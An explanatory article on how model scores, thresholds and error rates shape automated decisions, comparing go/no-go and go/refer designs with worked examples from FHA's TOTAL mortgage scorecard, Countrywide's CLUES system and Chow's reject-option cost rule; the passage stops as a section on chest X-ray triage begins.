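# Neural network scores in human decisions: go/no-go designs, go/refer designs, and the person who makes the final call

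## What a model's score is and what its error rates mean

A neural network score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a model gives a case to estimate how likely something is, such as that a borrower will default or that a scan contains a tumour. Banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use these scores to make decisions about people. Some decide by the score alone. Others keep a person involved, though what that person does varies a good deal. Comparing these arrangements requires some understanding of how a score is produced and how to count its errors.

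### From past cases to a score

A neural network uses many steps of simple arithmetic to turn a list of numbers into a score. The numbers describe a case, such as the income and debts on a loan application or the brightness of each pixel in a scan. The network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve to the next layer. In a network that estimates a single probability, the last unit typically uses the logistic curve, which converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88, and a sum of −4.6 becomes 0.01.

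The weights get their values in training. Developers collect past cases with known outcomes and label each one 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. They run the cases through the network and compute a loss, a single number for how badly the scores fit the labels. The standard loss for this kind of task is cross-entropy, in which the penalty for each case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. If a borrower defaulted, the penalty is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9, 2.3 for a score of 0.1, and 4.6 for a score of 0.01, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

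An algorithm called backpropagation then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the training program nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) explains that developers usually repeat this on small batches of cases because going through all the data for every nudge would take too much computing. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, and a new case goes through the same arithmetic to produce a score.

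The score reflects how cases with similar scores turned out in the records, so its meaning depends on what the developers chose to record as the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that widely used healthcare tools predict a patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need, because billing records contain costs. A high score from such a tool means the patient is expected to be expensive to treat, and it indicates illness only as far as costs follow need.

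### A threshold, and an action on each side

Before a bank can act on a score of 0.27, someone has to choose two possible actions and a threshold, the score at which the system switches from one action to the other.

Bandeira and colleagues call the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the network's weights unchanged but puts more cases above the threshold, including some the organisation wants to catch and some it does not. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Bandeira and colleagues consider a threshold of 0.5, which many people treat as the natural choice, suitable only when the two outcomes are about equally common and the two kinds of mistake are about equally serious. They add that it is rarely the best choice in practice.

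The action taken on a prediction is also a separate choice. Courts in the United States use tools, usually statistical scorecards rather than neural networks, to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Liu and colleagues note that the same prediction informs decisions about jail before trial and about supervised release, which can mean electronic monitoring or a counsellor. The prediction alone is not a reason to prefer one use over the other. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should come from medical reasoning about the particular decision. They object to the common habit of picking the threshold that maximises a statistical measure.

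A lot of technical work stops at the prediction. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) quotes an earlier study of bail decisions that described the chain as "Data → Prediction → Decision" and criticized machine-learning applications for typically attending only to the link between data and prediction.

### Ten thousand cases

In this example, an organisation has 10,000 cases, of which 100 are bad. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A bad case is one the organisation wants to catch, such as a loan that will default, a scan with a tumour or a false claim. A model scores every case, and the organisation flags those that score at or above its threshold.

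| | Bad cases | Good cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 (true positives) | 990 (false positives) | 1,085 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *base rate*, which medical papers call prevalence, is the share of all cases that are bad, here 1%. A *false positive* is a good case that the model flags, and a *false negative* is a bad case that it misses. ("Positive" means that the model flagged the case, not that the result is good.) *Sensitivity* is the share of bad cases that the model flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of good cases that it does not flag, here 8,910 of 9,900, or 90%.

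Of the 1,085 flagged files, 95 are bad, so a person who opens one has about a 9% chance of finding a bad case. Statisticians call that share the *positive predictive value*. It is low even though both figures look respectable, because good cases outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, and a tenth of the good cases is many more files than nearly all of the bad ones.

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that a model flags, but people easily take "95% sensitivity" to mean that a flagged case is 95% likely to be bad. Van Calster and colleagues explain the difference as one of direction. Sensitivity and specificity describe how often the model is right given the true outcome, while predictive value describes how likely the outcome is given the flag. A person deciding a case has the score but doesn't yet know the outcome, so they need the predictive value, which is often not the figure in the product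 brochure.

The brochure may well give *accuracy* instead, the share of all cases that the model gets right. Here that is 95 plus 8,910 out of 10,000, or about 90%, even though more than nine in ten of the flags are wrong. Accuracy is high because most of the cases the model gets right are the 8,910 good ones it left alone. A program that flags nothing would be 99% accurate on the same cases while missing every bad one. Accuracy also gives each of the 5 missed cases the same weight as each of the 990 false alarms, but Van Calster and colleagues observe that in medicine the two mistakes almost never have equal consequences.

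Although a flag is a poor basis for a verdict on any one person, the model is still good for sorting files. A flagged case is nearly nine times as likely to be bad as a case picked at random, and only about one in 1,800 of the 8,915 unflagged cases is bad.

The 9% applies only at this base rate. If 10% of the cases are bad and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model flags 950 bad cases and 900 good ones, so a flag is right about half the time. If half of all cases are bad, a flag is right about 90% of the time. These figures are approximate, because sensitivity and specificity also tend to shift somewhat when the mix of cases changes. An organisation that buys a model tested on an even mix of good and bad cases, then runs it on a population where bad cases are rare, should expect far more false alarms per bad case caught than the test showed. Liu and colleagues warn more broadly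 that buyers often cannot rely on a vendor's performance figures, because developers usually build these models for a population, task or setting that differs from the buyer's.

### Calibration

The table shows only whether each case was flagged, so it leaves out most of the information in the score. A score of 0.10 is supposed to mean a 10% chance of the outcome. *Calibration* is how closely scores match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated and gives 500 cases a score of 0.10, about 50 of them should have the outcome.

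Calibration differs from the ability to rank cases. A model that gave every one of the 10,000 cases a score of 0.01 would match the overall frequency exactly but would not help anyone find the bad ones. A model can also rank cases well and be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues examined ADNEX, a statistical model (not a neural network) that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women. Across all pairs of one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, the model gave the malignant case the higher score 91% of the time. But its probabilities were too low overall, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than they added up to. Van Calster and colleagues add that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change the ranking, but would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery.

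Bad calibration is a problem for an agency that applies a fixed threshold of 10%, and for a doctor who reads "10%" on a screen and takes it as the true probability. It is tolerable for an agency that has staff to review 500 files and simply takes the 500 highest scores. Classifiers are often overconfident, with scores too near 0 or 1, although *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that some recent models are among the best calibrated.

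### Three roles for a model

When a model decides alone, the threshold determines the outcome of every case, and nobody reviews the file. If the system refuses flagged cases and clears the rest, the table's 990 false positives are wrong refusals and its 5 false negatives are wrong clearances.

A model can also decide some cases and refer the others to a person. Researchers have studied this "reject option" since 1970, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods. The model abstains when it is likely to be wrong, and a human expert can take the case. "Reject" in this literature means that the model declines to make a prediction, not that an applicant is turned down. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds. The system automatically decides the cases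 at either end, accepting or rejecting them, and human reviewers get the ambiguous ones in the middle. Some organisations let the machine clear cases but never refuse them.

The model can also advise a person who decides every case. The person weighs the score with other evidence and may go against it. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, clearly distinguishes this role from the previous one. It aims to automate part of a large volume of decisions, whereas most work on AI assistance tries to help with each decision.

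People use the phrase "human in the loop" for both arrangements that involve a person. Muric and Minton apply it to their two-threshold design, in which the machine settles the clear cases by itself. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, looked at several systems described this way and found that in many of them the human is in control and the AI only supports. They propose calling these systems "AI-in-the-loop". People also use the phrase for giving a model feedback during training, which is not oversight of decisions. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, judge a typical definition, that human input stays in the decision process "at some level", to be so vague that it is practically meaningless. They also suspect that the vagueness is convenient, since the phrase implies safety without committing anyone to describe what the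 human does. That motive is hard to prove, but their criticism of the definition seems right.

The ambiguity matters because the person can catch different mistakes in each arrangement. Suppose the organisation in the table clears every unflagged case and refers every flagged one to a reviewer. Reviewers open 1,085 files. The 990 false positives among them create extra work, but they become wrong refusals only if the reviewer also gets them wrong. Reviewers cannot catch the 5 bad cases among the 8,915 that were cleared, because nobody opens those files. If the model only advises, reviewers read all 10,000 files, which costs the organisation more. They can then catch those 5 bad cases, though they may still clear any of the 95 that the model correctly flagged.

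## Go/no-go and go/refer: what the machine is allowed to decide

An organisation that uses a model must decide which outcomes the model may impose without a person's involvement. A *go* lets a case proceed with nobody examining it, and a *no-go* refuses, removes or excludes the case. The organisation can let the model give only a *go*, only a *no-go*, both or neither, which makes four possible designs.

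| Design | May the machine clear a case alone? | May it refuse a case alone? | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Go/refer | Yes | No | Every case the machine does not clear |
| No-go/refer | No | Yes | Every case the machine does not refuse |
| Three-way | Yes | Yes | The cases in between |

Go/no-go and go/refer designs can use the same model and threshold and differ only in what happens to flagged cases. A three-way design needs two thresholds, as in the system Muric and Minton describe.

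No-go/refer is uncommon in its pure form because people have to read nearly everything. A small forum whose volunteers approve every post before it appears could use it, with a filter that deletes the most obvious spam and leaves the rest to the volunteers. A large platform that automatically removes only the clearest banned content has a three-way design if its unflagged posts stay up without anyone looking at them, because the machine is then clearing those posts. Checking what happens to the cases that no person opens helps to classify a system.

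### The 10,000 cases under two designs

Under go/no-go, the organisation in the earlier example refuses all 1,085 flagged cases, of which 990 are good and 95 are bad. It passes the other 5 bad cases.

Under go/refer, the same 1,085 cases go to a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer is right on 90% of good cases and 90% of bad ones. The reviewer refuses 99 of the 990 good cases and clears 9 or 10 of the 95 bad ones. The 5 bad cases that the machine cleared still pass.

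| | Go/no-go | Go/refer |
|---|---|---|
| Good cases refused | 990 | 99 |
| Bad cases cleared | 5 | 14 or 15 |
| Cases a person reads | 0 | 1,085 |

Go/refer avoids refusing 891 good cases, but it lets 9 or 10 more bad cases through and requires someone to read 1,085 files. Whether it is the better design depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

When a reviewer sees only flagged cases, a wrong refusal requires mistakes by both the machine and the reviewer, while a mistake by either is enough for a wrong clearance. At a fixed threshold, adding the reviewer therefore can't increase wrong refusals or reduce wrong clearances, regardless of the reviewer's skill.

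The reviewer refuses about 185 cases, and 99 of them are good, so more than half of the refusals are still mistakes. The base rate is again the reason, since good cases outnumber bad ones by about ten to one even in the flagged pile.

The 90% figure may also be too high. The model flagged those 990 good cases because they look like bad ones, and a reviewer who sees the same information may find them confusing too. If the reviewer gets only 70% of them right, the wrong refusals rise from 99 to 297.

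### Passport e-gates

An automated passport gate is a simple go/refer system, and modern ones typically use a neural network. The gate photographs the traveller and reads the stored photo from the passport's chip. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system scores how similar the two lists are. If the score reaches the threshold and the other passport checks raise no problem, the gate opens, which is the "go". Otherwise the traveller goes to a border officer, and only the officer can refuse entry.

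A wrong clearance at the gate lets an impostor through on someone else's passport. The gate makes a needless referral when the network fails to recognise a genuine traveller, perhaps because of an old photo or bad lighting. Very few travellers are impostors, so nearly everyone the gate sends to the desk for a poor match is who they claim to be. Most of them lose only a few minutes, but a mortgage applicant who is referred can lose much more.

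### Countrywide's underwriting program

An underwriter judges whether a loan is an acceptable risk. In February 1993 Countrywide, an American mortgage lender, began using a program called CLUES to do part of that job. CLUES applied rules that people had written (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995, *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System*); it was not a neural network. It used selected information from the loan application, the credit report and the property appraisal to either approve the loan or send it to an underwriter. The "go" was a full approval, and Countrywide then funded the loan with no further review.

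By 1995 CLUES was processing more than 8,500 loans a month in over 300 branches. Talebzadeh and colleagues say it was built to raise the branches' capacity, make underwriting more consistent and cut the cost of each loan. A lender can get most of those savings by automating the easy approvals, so it has little need to automate refusals.

CLUES also gave the underwriter a starting point. According to American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages*, the expert system either approved an application or flagged problem items, using guidelines on matters such as income, cash reserves and the ability to handle debt.

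### The TOTAL scorecard: Accept or Refer

The US Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures private lenders against losses when borrowers default. Many of its borrowers have low incomes or are buying a first home. Lenders used to score FHA applications with software from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The two companies' scorecards sometimes gave contradictory results for the same borrower, and FHA could not see how they weighted the evidence. In 2004 FHA replaced them with its own scorecard, called TOTAL. This history comes from *Mortgage Financing* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

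TOTAL began as a statistical scorecard that used a logit model. The model adds up weighted facts about the borrower and the loan and passes the sum through the logistic curve, much like a neural network with only an output unit. FHA's contractor fitted the weights to 14,685 loans from 1992, of which 4,818 had ended in an insurance claim.

The TOTAL scorecard has two outputs, "Accept" and "Refer", so it cannot refuse a loan. GAO reported that the threshold in 2006 accepted 65 to 70% of applications and referred the rest. FHA and its partners had chosen that threshold, according to GAO, so that underwriters could concentrate on marginal borrowers. HUD's *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2003), the regulation that introduced the scorecard, forbids lenders to use the scorecard's results as the basis for rejecting any applicant and requires full manual underwriting after every Refer.

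HUD also limits the Accept. Its *TOTAL Scorecard* page states that a lender may not accept or deny a loan solely on TOTAL's assessment. The "go" is therefore narrower than it was at Countrywide. After an Accept, no underwriter has to judge the borrower's credit, but people still check other parts of the file.

### One application, two paths

When a salaried renter applies for a loan to buy a house, the lender enters the loan size, the house's value and the applicant's debts into an underwriting program, which fetches the credit records and passes everything to TOTAL. If TOTAL returns an Accept, the program runs further credit checks, and failing one of them can still change the Accept to a Refer.

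After a final Accept, the lender must verify the figures that went into the score, including income, debts, savings and the full monthly mortgage payment. HUD's *Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015), a section of its handbook for lenders, adds that an underwriter must still review the appraisal of the house. The lender generally does not need to analyse the applicant's credit history.

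After a Refer, an underwriter reviews the whole file, and the applicant has to supply more documents. A 2004 FHA user guide, since replaced, compares the two paths.

| Evidence | After Accept | After Refer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statements, if the bank has not confirmed the balance | Latest month | Latest two months |
| Gaps in employment in the last two years | Explain gaps over 60 days | Explain gaps over 30 days |
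| Rent history | None | Latest 12 months, if the credit report lacks it |
| Past credit problems | Proof of having paid any court judgments | The same proof, with an explanation of major problems and of recent minor ones |
| Shares or bonds that will pay for the purchase | Two months of statements | Three months of statements and proof of sale |

The underwriter then has to decide whether the applicant can afford the loan. FHA's older rules set standard ratios of debt to income but let underwriters exceed them without limit if they cited at least one "compensating factor", a strength that offsets the risk. HUD (2013) replaced that discretion with ceilings for manually underwritten loans, to take effect in March 2014 at the earliest. The mortgage payment may normally take up to 31% of gross income, and all fixed debt payments, including the mortgage, up to 43%. For an applicant with a credit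 score of 580 or more, these limits rise to 37% and 47% with one compensating factor, or 40% and 50% with two.

For an applicant who earns $5,000 a month, the standard limits allow a mortgage payment of $1,550 and total debt payments of $2,150. One compensating factor, such as savings equal to three monthly payments or a new housing payment barely higher than the old one, raises the limits to $1,850 and $2,350. Two factors raise them to $2,000 and $2,500. Applicants with a credit score below 580, or too little credit history to have a score, stay at the standard limits apart from a small allowance for energy-efficient homes. Every borrower buying a one- or two-unit property through manual underwriting also needs at least one month's payment in reserve.

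The lender must also downgrade an Accept to a Refer by hand under any of ten conditions listed in HUD's 2015 handbook. Some are specific: a bankruptcy that ended less than two years earlier, a foreclosure within the past three years, $1,000 or more in disputed overdue accounts, or a fall of more than 20% in business income. Others are open-ended, such as a file with information TOTAL cannot evaluate. After a downgrade, the lender must stop using the underwriting program and apply all the manual rules.

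Smaller discrepancies require the lender to rescore the loan. This applies if the applicant's verified income is more than 5% below the figure the lender entered, or if verified savings are more than 10% below.

These checks catch some wrong clearances that a pure go/refer design would miss, because someone at the lender still handles the accepted files. But that person mostly confirms facts, so a borrower who is likely to default can pass every check if their documents are accurate.

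### A neural network that copied underwriters

In 1988, before CLUES, Collins and colleagues trained a system of several neural networks on the past decisions of mortgage insurance underwriters. Reilly's *Adaptive Pattern Recognition Using a Multi Neural Network Learning System* describes a system of this type, in which a controller combines the networks' responses and directs each network's training towards the decisions it handles best.

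On cases it had not seen before, the 1988 system largely agreed with the underwriters. Collins and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that underwriters often disagreed with one another and applied their own guidelines inconsistently. Where the system and an underwriter differed, the system's answer was more consistent with the guidelines.

That result does not show that the network was better at spotting bad loans, because its training labels recorded underwriters' decisions, not whether borrowers later repaid. A network trained this way can learn the underwriters' habits and average out some of their inconsistency, but still reproduce any mistake that most of them share. TOTAL's labels recorded insurance claims, which are much closer to what FHA wants to predict.

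The finding about underwriters matters for any go/refer design, because if underwriters disagree about the same file, the outcome of a referral depends partly on which underwriter reviews it. The single figure of 90% in the worked example does not show that variation.

### Why organisations withhold refusal

The most common argument for go/refer is that a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong clearance, so a person should confirm refusals. This is often true for an individual applicant, who may lose a home over an error, while the insurer can spread the cost of one bad loan over many others. But when software clears scans as normal and refers the rest to a radiologist, a wrong clearance may be a missed cancer. Go/refer then lets the machine make the more dangerous mistake without human review. The argument therefore supports withholding from the machine whichever decision does more harm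 when wrong, which is not always refusal.

The model may also lack relevant context. A mortgage file may contain a letter explaining that the borrower missed payments because of a hospital stay, but a scorecard with no field for the letter cannot use it. In *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System* (1995), Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe described this as a weakness of statistical scoring for home loans, where mitigating circumstances are common. GE's mortgage insurance business had by then used their system, GENIUS, nationwide for two years to advise underwriters. One of its four recommendations was "Decline", but the underwriter decided whether to refuse the application.

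Missing context can also hide a borrower's problems, so HUD requires lenders to downgrade an Accept when the file contains something TOTAL cannot evaluate. Go/refer has an advantage when the missing context would help the applicant, because a reviewer opens every file that might end in refusal and the applicant's explanation has at least a chance to count.

Another weakness of TOTAL was that FHA built it only from loans it had agreed to insure, because it had no other data at the time. GAO warned that the scorecard might work less well for applicants with poorer credit, because the data left out people whom lenders had turned away. An automatic refusal would mostly affect these applicants. The same gap is a reason to worry about Accepts, and GAO thought the threshold might be letting through too many loans that would default.

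Organisations also have to explain refusals, which applicants question more often than approvals. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what to fix, and some laws require lenders to give reasons. Golibersuch and colleagues listed poor explanation among the drawbacks of machine-learning methods, including neural networks. GE had already tried neural networks for the task and dropped them for unspecified technical and business reasons. Explanation methods have improved since 1995, but an underwriter who has read the file can still identify the debt that decided the case and discuss it with the applicant.

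Referral also works as an automatic appeal. If a machine refuses applicants outright, they must find out that they can appeal and then do so, and many never will. Under go/refer, a person reviews the case before any refusal takes effect. How much this protects applicants depends on whether the reviewer really reconsiders the case.

### What referral costs the applicant

Referral can still harm applicants because it can be slow. Countrywide told BankTech that an underwriter's answer took up to a week before automation, and that its software could produce a decision within 30 seconds. When most applicants get an answer almost immediately, a referred applicant who waits a week is at a disadvantage, especially if a seller is weighing several offers.

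Referred applicants also have to provide more documents, some of them to explain details that look suspicious. Under the FHA guide, a referred applicant had to explain a six-week gap between jobs and an old collection notice, while an accepted applicant with the same history did not. In the worked example, 990 of the 1,085 people who would face such questions were good cases.

These burdens fall more heavily on some groups. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data on US mortgage applications and found that automated underwriting systems were less likely to approve minority applicants, although the systems do not use race. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned. Such observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' denials, so the finding is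 not evidence that the software misjudged people. But even a lender that never refuses anyone automatically will send minority applicants to slower human review more often.

### Whether a Refer lowers the chance of approval

Referred applicants are riskier on average, so a lower approval rate among them would prove little. A fair test would compare applicants with nearly the same score, some just on the Accept side of the threshold and some just on the Refer side. An applicant whom a go/no-go system would have refused can only benefit from referral. It is harder to establish whether a Refer leaves people worse off than an Accept would have, when their finances are the same.

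For FHA loans, a Refer can amount to a refusal, because the two paths have different rules. The ceilings that HUD announced in 2013 on debt payments as a share of income apply only to manual underwriting. Suppose an applicant earning $5,000 a month would owe $2,600 a month in total, or 52% of income. TOTAL could accept the loan, but after a Refer no underwriter could approve it, however strong the rest of the file. *HUD updates FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (Cooley and Booth-Dornfeld, 2019) cites an FHA report in which about a quarter of purchase loans in the 2018 fiscal year went to borrowers with debt payments above 50% of income. After a Refer, borrowers like these would have had to borrow less or pay off other debts to have a chance of approval.

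Lenders may also avoid referred applicants whom the rules would allow them to accept. HUD wrote in 2013 that it wanted clearer standards to overcome lenders' "uncertainty and resistance to manually underwritten, credit-worthy FHA borrowers". HUD gave no measurements to support this description, but it is plausible, since a manual loan takes more staff time and leaves the lender answerable for a judgement it could otherwise have left to TOTAL. An Accept does not guarantee a loan either. In an earlier draft, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2021) note that lenders often set tougher standards than the automated systems do.

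FHA has also changed its referral rules several times, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. From April 2013, loans with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income had to go through manual underwriting even if TOTAL accepted them. FHA dropped that requirement in August 2016. FHA (2019) said this change had contributed to a significant increase in the higher-risk loans it insured, and in March 2019 it changed TOTAL to refer more of them again. If FHA was right about the cause, mandatory referral had been keeping some of these loans out. But borrowers and the market were changing over the same years, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

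According to HousingWire's *FHA says as many as 50,000 mortgages will be affected*, an FHA official estimated that the 2019 change would send 40,000 to 50,000 loans a year to an underwriter, or 4 to 5% of the mortgages that FHA insures. Lenders feared that some of their borrowers would face more than a review. Within weeks of the change, analysts quoted in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA’s Revised Policy* (2019) predicted that many of the newly flagged loans would never receive FHA insurance.

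Reducing approvals was part of FHA's aim, since some of the loans no longer approved would have defaulted and cost both the borrower and the insurance fund money. There is good evidence that a Refer can keep an applicant from getting an FHA loan, through tighter limits and probably through lenders' reluctance. That evidence doesn't show whether an underwriter who sees the word "Refer" judges the same finances more harshly than one who doesn't.

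## How error rates and costs set the thresholds

A system's choice to clear, refuse or refer a case should depend on how likely the case is to be bad and how much each mistake would cost. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a machine that can abstain from classifying a case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives Chow's rule in terms of costs: the machine should abstain when classifying a case has a higher expected cost than abstaining. When a person reviews those cases, the cost of abstaining is the cost of the review plus the cost of any mistakes the reviewer makes.

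### Two thresholds from three costs

Suppose a model gives a case a calibrated score p, the probability that the case is bad. A wrong clearance costs A, a wrong refusal costs R and a review costs r, all in the same units. For simplicity, this first version assumes that the reviewer is always right.

| Action | When it is a mistake | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The case is bad | pA |
| Refuse | The case is good | (1 − p)R |
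| Refer | Never | r |

The organisation should take whichever action costs least. It clears a case when pA is below r, that is, when p is below r/A. It refuses a case when (1 − p)R is below r, that is, when p is above 1 − r/R. It refers the cases in between.

Suppose wrongly clearing a case costs A = 100, wrongly refusing one costs R = 50, and a review costs r = 2. The organisation then clears cases that score below 2%, refuses those above 96%, and reviews the rest. The range sent for review is wide because a review costs much less than either mistake. For a case that scores 10%, clearing costs 10 on average and refusing costs 45, so the organisation reviews it at a cost of 2. For a case that scores 1%, clearing costs 1 on average, which is less than the cost of a review.

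Even if a wide range of scores triggers review, few cases may need it. If only 1% of cases are bad, a calibrated model that ranks cases well will give most cases a score below 2%.

Without reviewers, the organisation would clear cases scoring below 33% and refuse those scoring above, because both actions cost about 33 at that threshold. A review saves the most at that score. If a review cost more than 33, it would never be worthwhile, and a go/no-go design would be better.

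Only the ratios between the costs matter. A hospital can set a threshold for clearing scans by deciding how many extra readings it would accept to find one more tumour, without pricing a missed tumour in pounds. If it would accept 50, the threshold is 2%, and if it would accept 200, the threshold is 0.5%.

### Removing the machine's power to refuse

In a go/refer design, the organisation compares only the costs of clearing and referring. It still clears cases below 2% but sends everything else to a reviewer, even a case that scores 99.9%. Treating R as unlimited gives the same result, because the upper threshold, 1 − r/R, approaches 100% as R grows.

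With a perfect reviewer, this restriction costs very little. A case that scores 99% costs 0.5 on average to refuse automatically and 2 to review, so the organisation pays an extra 1.5 for the review. Many organisations would pay that for a decision that someone can explain to the applicant.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose instead that the reviewer passes 20% of the bad cases and refuses 10% of the good ones. These are invented rates, and measured ones vary a good deal from job to job. The cost of referring a case now includes both kinds of mistake:

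r + 0.2pA + 0.1(1 − p)R = 2 + 20p + 5(1 − p) = 7 + 15p

Clearing a case costs 100p, which is less than the 7 + 15p cost of referring it when p is below 7/85, or about 8%. Refusing the case costs 50(1 − p), which is less than the cost of referring it when p is above 43/65, or about 66%.

| Reviewer | Clear below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 2% | 96% |
| Passes 20% of bad cases, refuses 10% of good ones | 8% | 66% |
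| The same reviewer, with free reviews | 6% | 69% |
| The same reviewer, in a go/refer design | 8% | Never |

When the reviewer makes mistakes, fewer cases are worth referring, at both low and high scores. A case that scores 5% is almost certainly good, but referring it creates a 10% chance that this reviewer wrongly refuses it. Referring it costs 7.75 on average, against 5 for clearing it. At 80%, the reviewer may let a bad case through, and referral costs 19 on average, against 10 for automatic refusal.

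Staff time has only a small effect on the thresholds. They barely move when r is zero, as in the third row, so an organisation with unlimited free reviews from this person should still not refer everything. A reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would be worse than no reviewer, whatever the score.

The arithmetic is correct only if the reviewer is equally reliable at every score, which is probably untrue. Reviewers may find a blatant fraud easier to recognise than a borderline one. If they do, the upper threshold should be higher than 66%.

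A fallible reviewer also raises the cost of go/refer. At a score of 99%, an automatic refusal still costs 0.5, but referral now costs almost 22, because the reviewer passes a fifth of the bad cases. Making R unlimited also no longer represents the design, because reviewers would sometimes refuse good cases too, at unlimited cost, and the lowest-cost policy would be to clear everyone. A ban on machine refusals makes more sense as a rule about who may refuse people than as a claim that wrong refusals are infinitely harmful.

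### Error against automation

An organisation that cannot estimate A and R can still examine how the machine's error rate changes as it decides more cases. The organisation ranks past cases from least to most likely for the machine to get wrong, has the machine decide them in that order, and plots the error rate among the decided cases against the share of all cases decided. The example below uses 1,000 invented cases in four groups.

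| Group | Chance that the machine is wrong | Cumulative share automated | Cumulative mistakes | Error rate among automated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easiest cases | 1% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |
| Next 200 | 5% | 80% | 16 | 2.0% |
| Next 100 | 15% | 90% | 31 | 3.4% |
| 100 hardest cases | 40% | 100% | 71 | 7.1% |

If the machine decides everything, it makes 71 mistakes. Referring the 100 hardest cases to a person removes 40 of those mistakes, referring the next 100 removes 15, and referring the 200 after that removes only 10.

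Chow's rule picks out one point on the curve. Suppose that both kinds of mistake cost 50 and a perfect review costs 2. A review is then worth its cost whenever the machine has more than a 4% chance of being wrong, so the organisation should automate the first 600 cases and refer the other 400. An organisation that aimed for "under 4% error" would have automated 900 cases, because the low error rate on the earlier cases keeps the average under 4% even though the rate on the last ones is higher.

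Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. If the scores are calibrated, the extra cases accepted at a slightly looser threshold will go wrong about as often as their scores predict, and adding up the expected errors across these small groups gives the total. An organisation can therefore estimate its error rate before it knows how its cases turned out. This method fails if the scores are miscalibrated, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections either.

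The curve leaves out the reviewers' mistakes, so a system can look better by referring its hardest cases to people who also get them wrong. It also weights wrong clearances and wrong refusals equally. For a go/refer design, a more useful chart plots the share of cleared cases that are bad, because a wrong clearance is the only final mistake the machine can make.

### Starting from the number of reviews

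Because a team of reviewers can read only so many files in a week, Muric and Minton start from a limit on the number of reviews and look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best result within it. They simulated 10,000 cases at a time, tried 900 pairs of thresholds, and repeated each trial 100 times. The best pairs for different review loads form a curve that an organisation can use to look up the best result for a given number of reviews.

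They judged most results by *F1*, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by that number plus the false positives and false negatives. It doesn't count the good cases that the model correctly left unflagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, where the model flagged 95 bad cases and 990 good ones, F1 is therefore only 0.16, although accuracy is 90%.

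In a simulation where half of the scores cluster near 0 and half near 1, having a person review 20% of cases raised F1 from about 0.88 to about 0.93. Further reviews brought smaller gains. Muric and Minton then applied the method to their own record-matching software, which decides whether two records describe the same thing. The software reached an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to a person.

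That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Muric and Minton did not have the correct answers for those pairs. They calculated F1 from the software's own scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. If the software was overconfident, the real F1 was lower. They also assumed perfect reviewers throughout, which makes referral look better than it would be in practice.

The choice of measure affects which cases people read. Muric and Minton show that reviewers should take the cases nearest to 50% if the aim is to maximise correct decisions. With A = 100 and R = 50, a review saves most near 33%, so a team with little time should begin there. F1 leads to a different set of cases, because its best cutoff is half of the highest F1 the system can reach. F1 also weighs false positives and false negatives equally. Muric and Minton mention that an organisation could use its own costs instead,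 but they don't develop that version, which would be more useful for lending or medicine.

They also found that scores mostly near 1 needed much less review than scores mostly near 0. They attributed this to confidence, which is doubtful because, with the settings they describe, the two sets of scores are mirror images with equal confidence. The more likely reason is that F1 ignores correctly cleared cases, which makes a system with few positives look worse.

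A fixed budget is harder to manage in a go/refer design than in a three-way one. A three-way system that runs short of reviewers can automatically refuse more cases, clear more, or both. A go/refer system can only clear more cases or let the queue grow, so a staff shortage leads to wrong clearances or delays.

### A silent trial of chest X-rays

Hospitals take more chest X-rays than any other kind of scan, and many show nothing wrong. If software could reliably identify some of the normal ones, radiologists would have fewer to read. A "go" would mean reporting a scan as normal without a radiologist looking at it.

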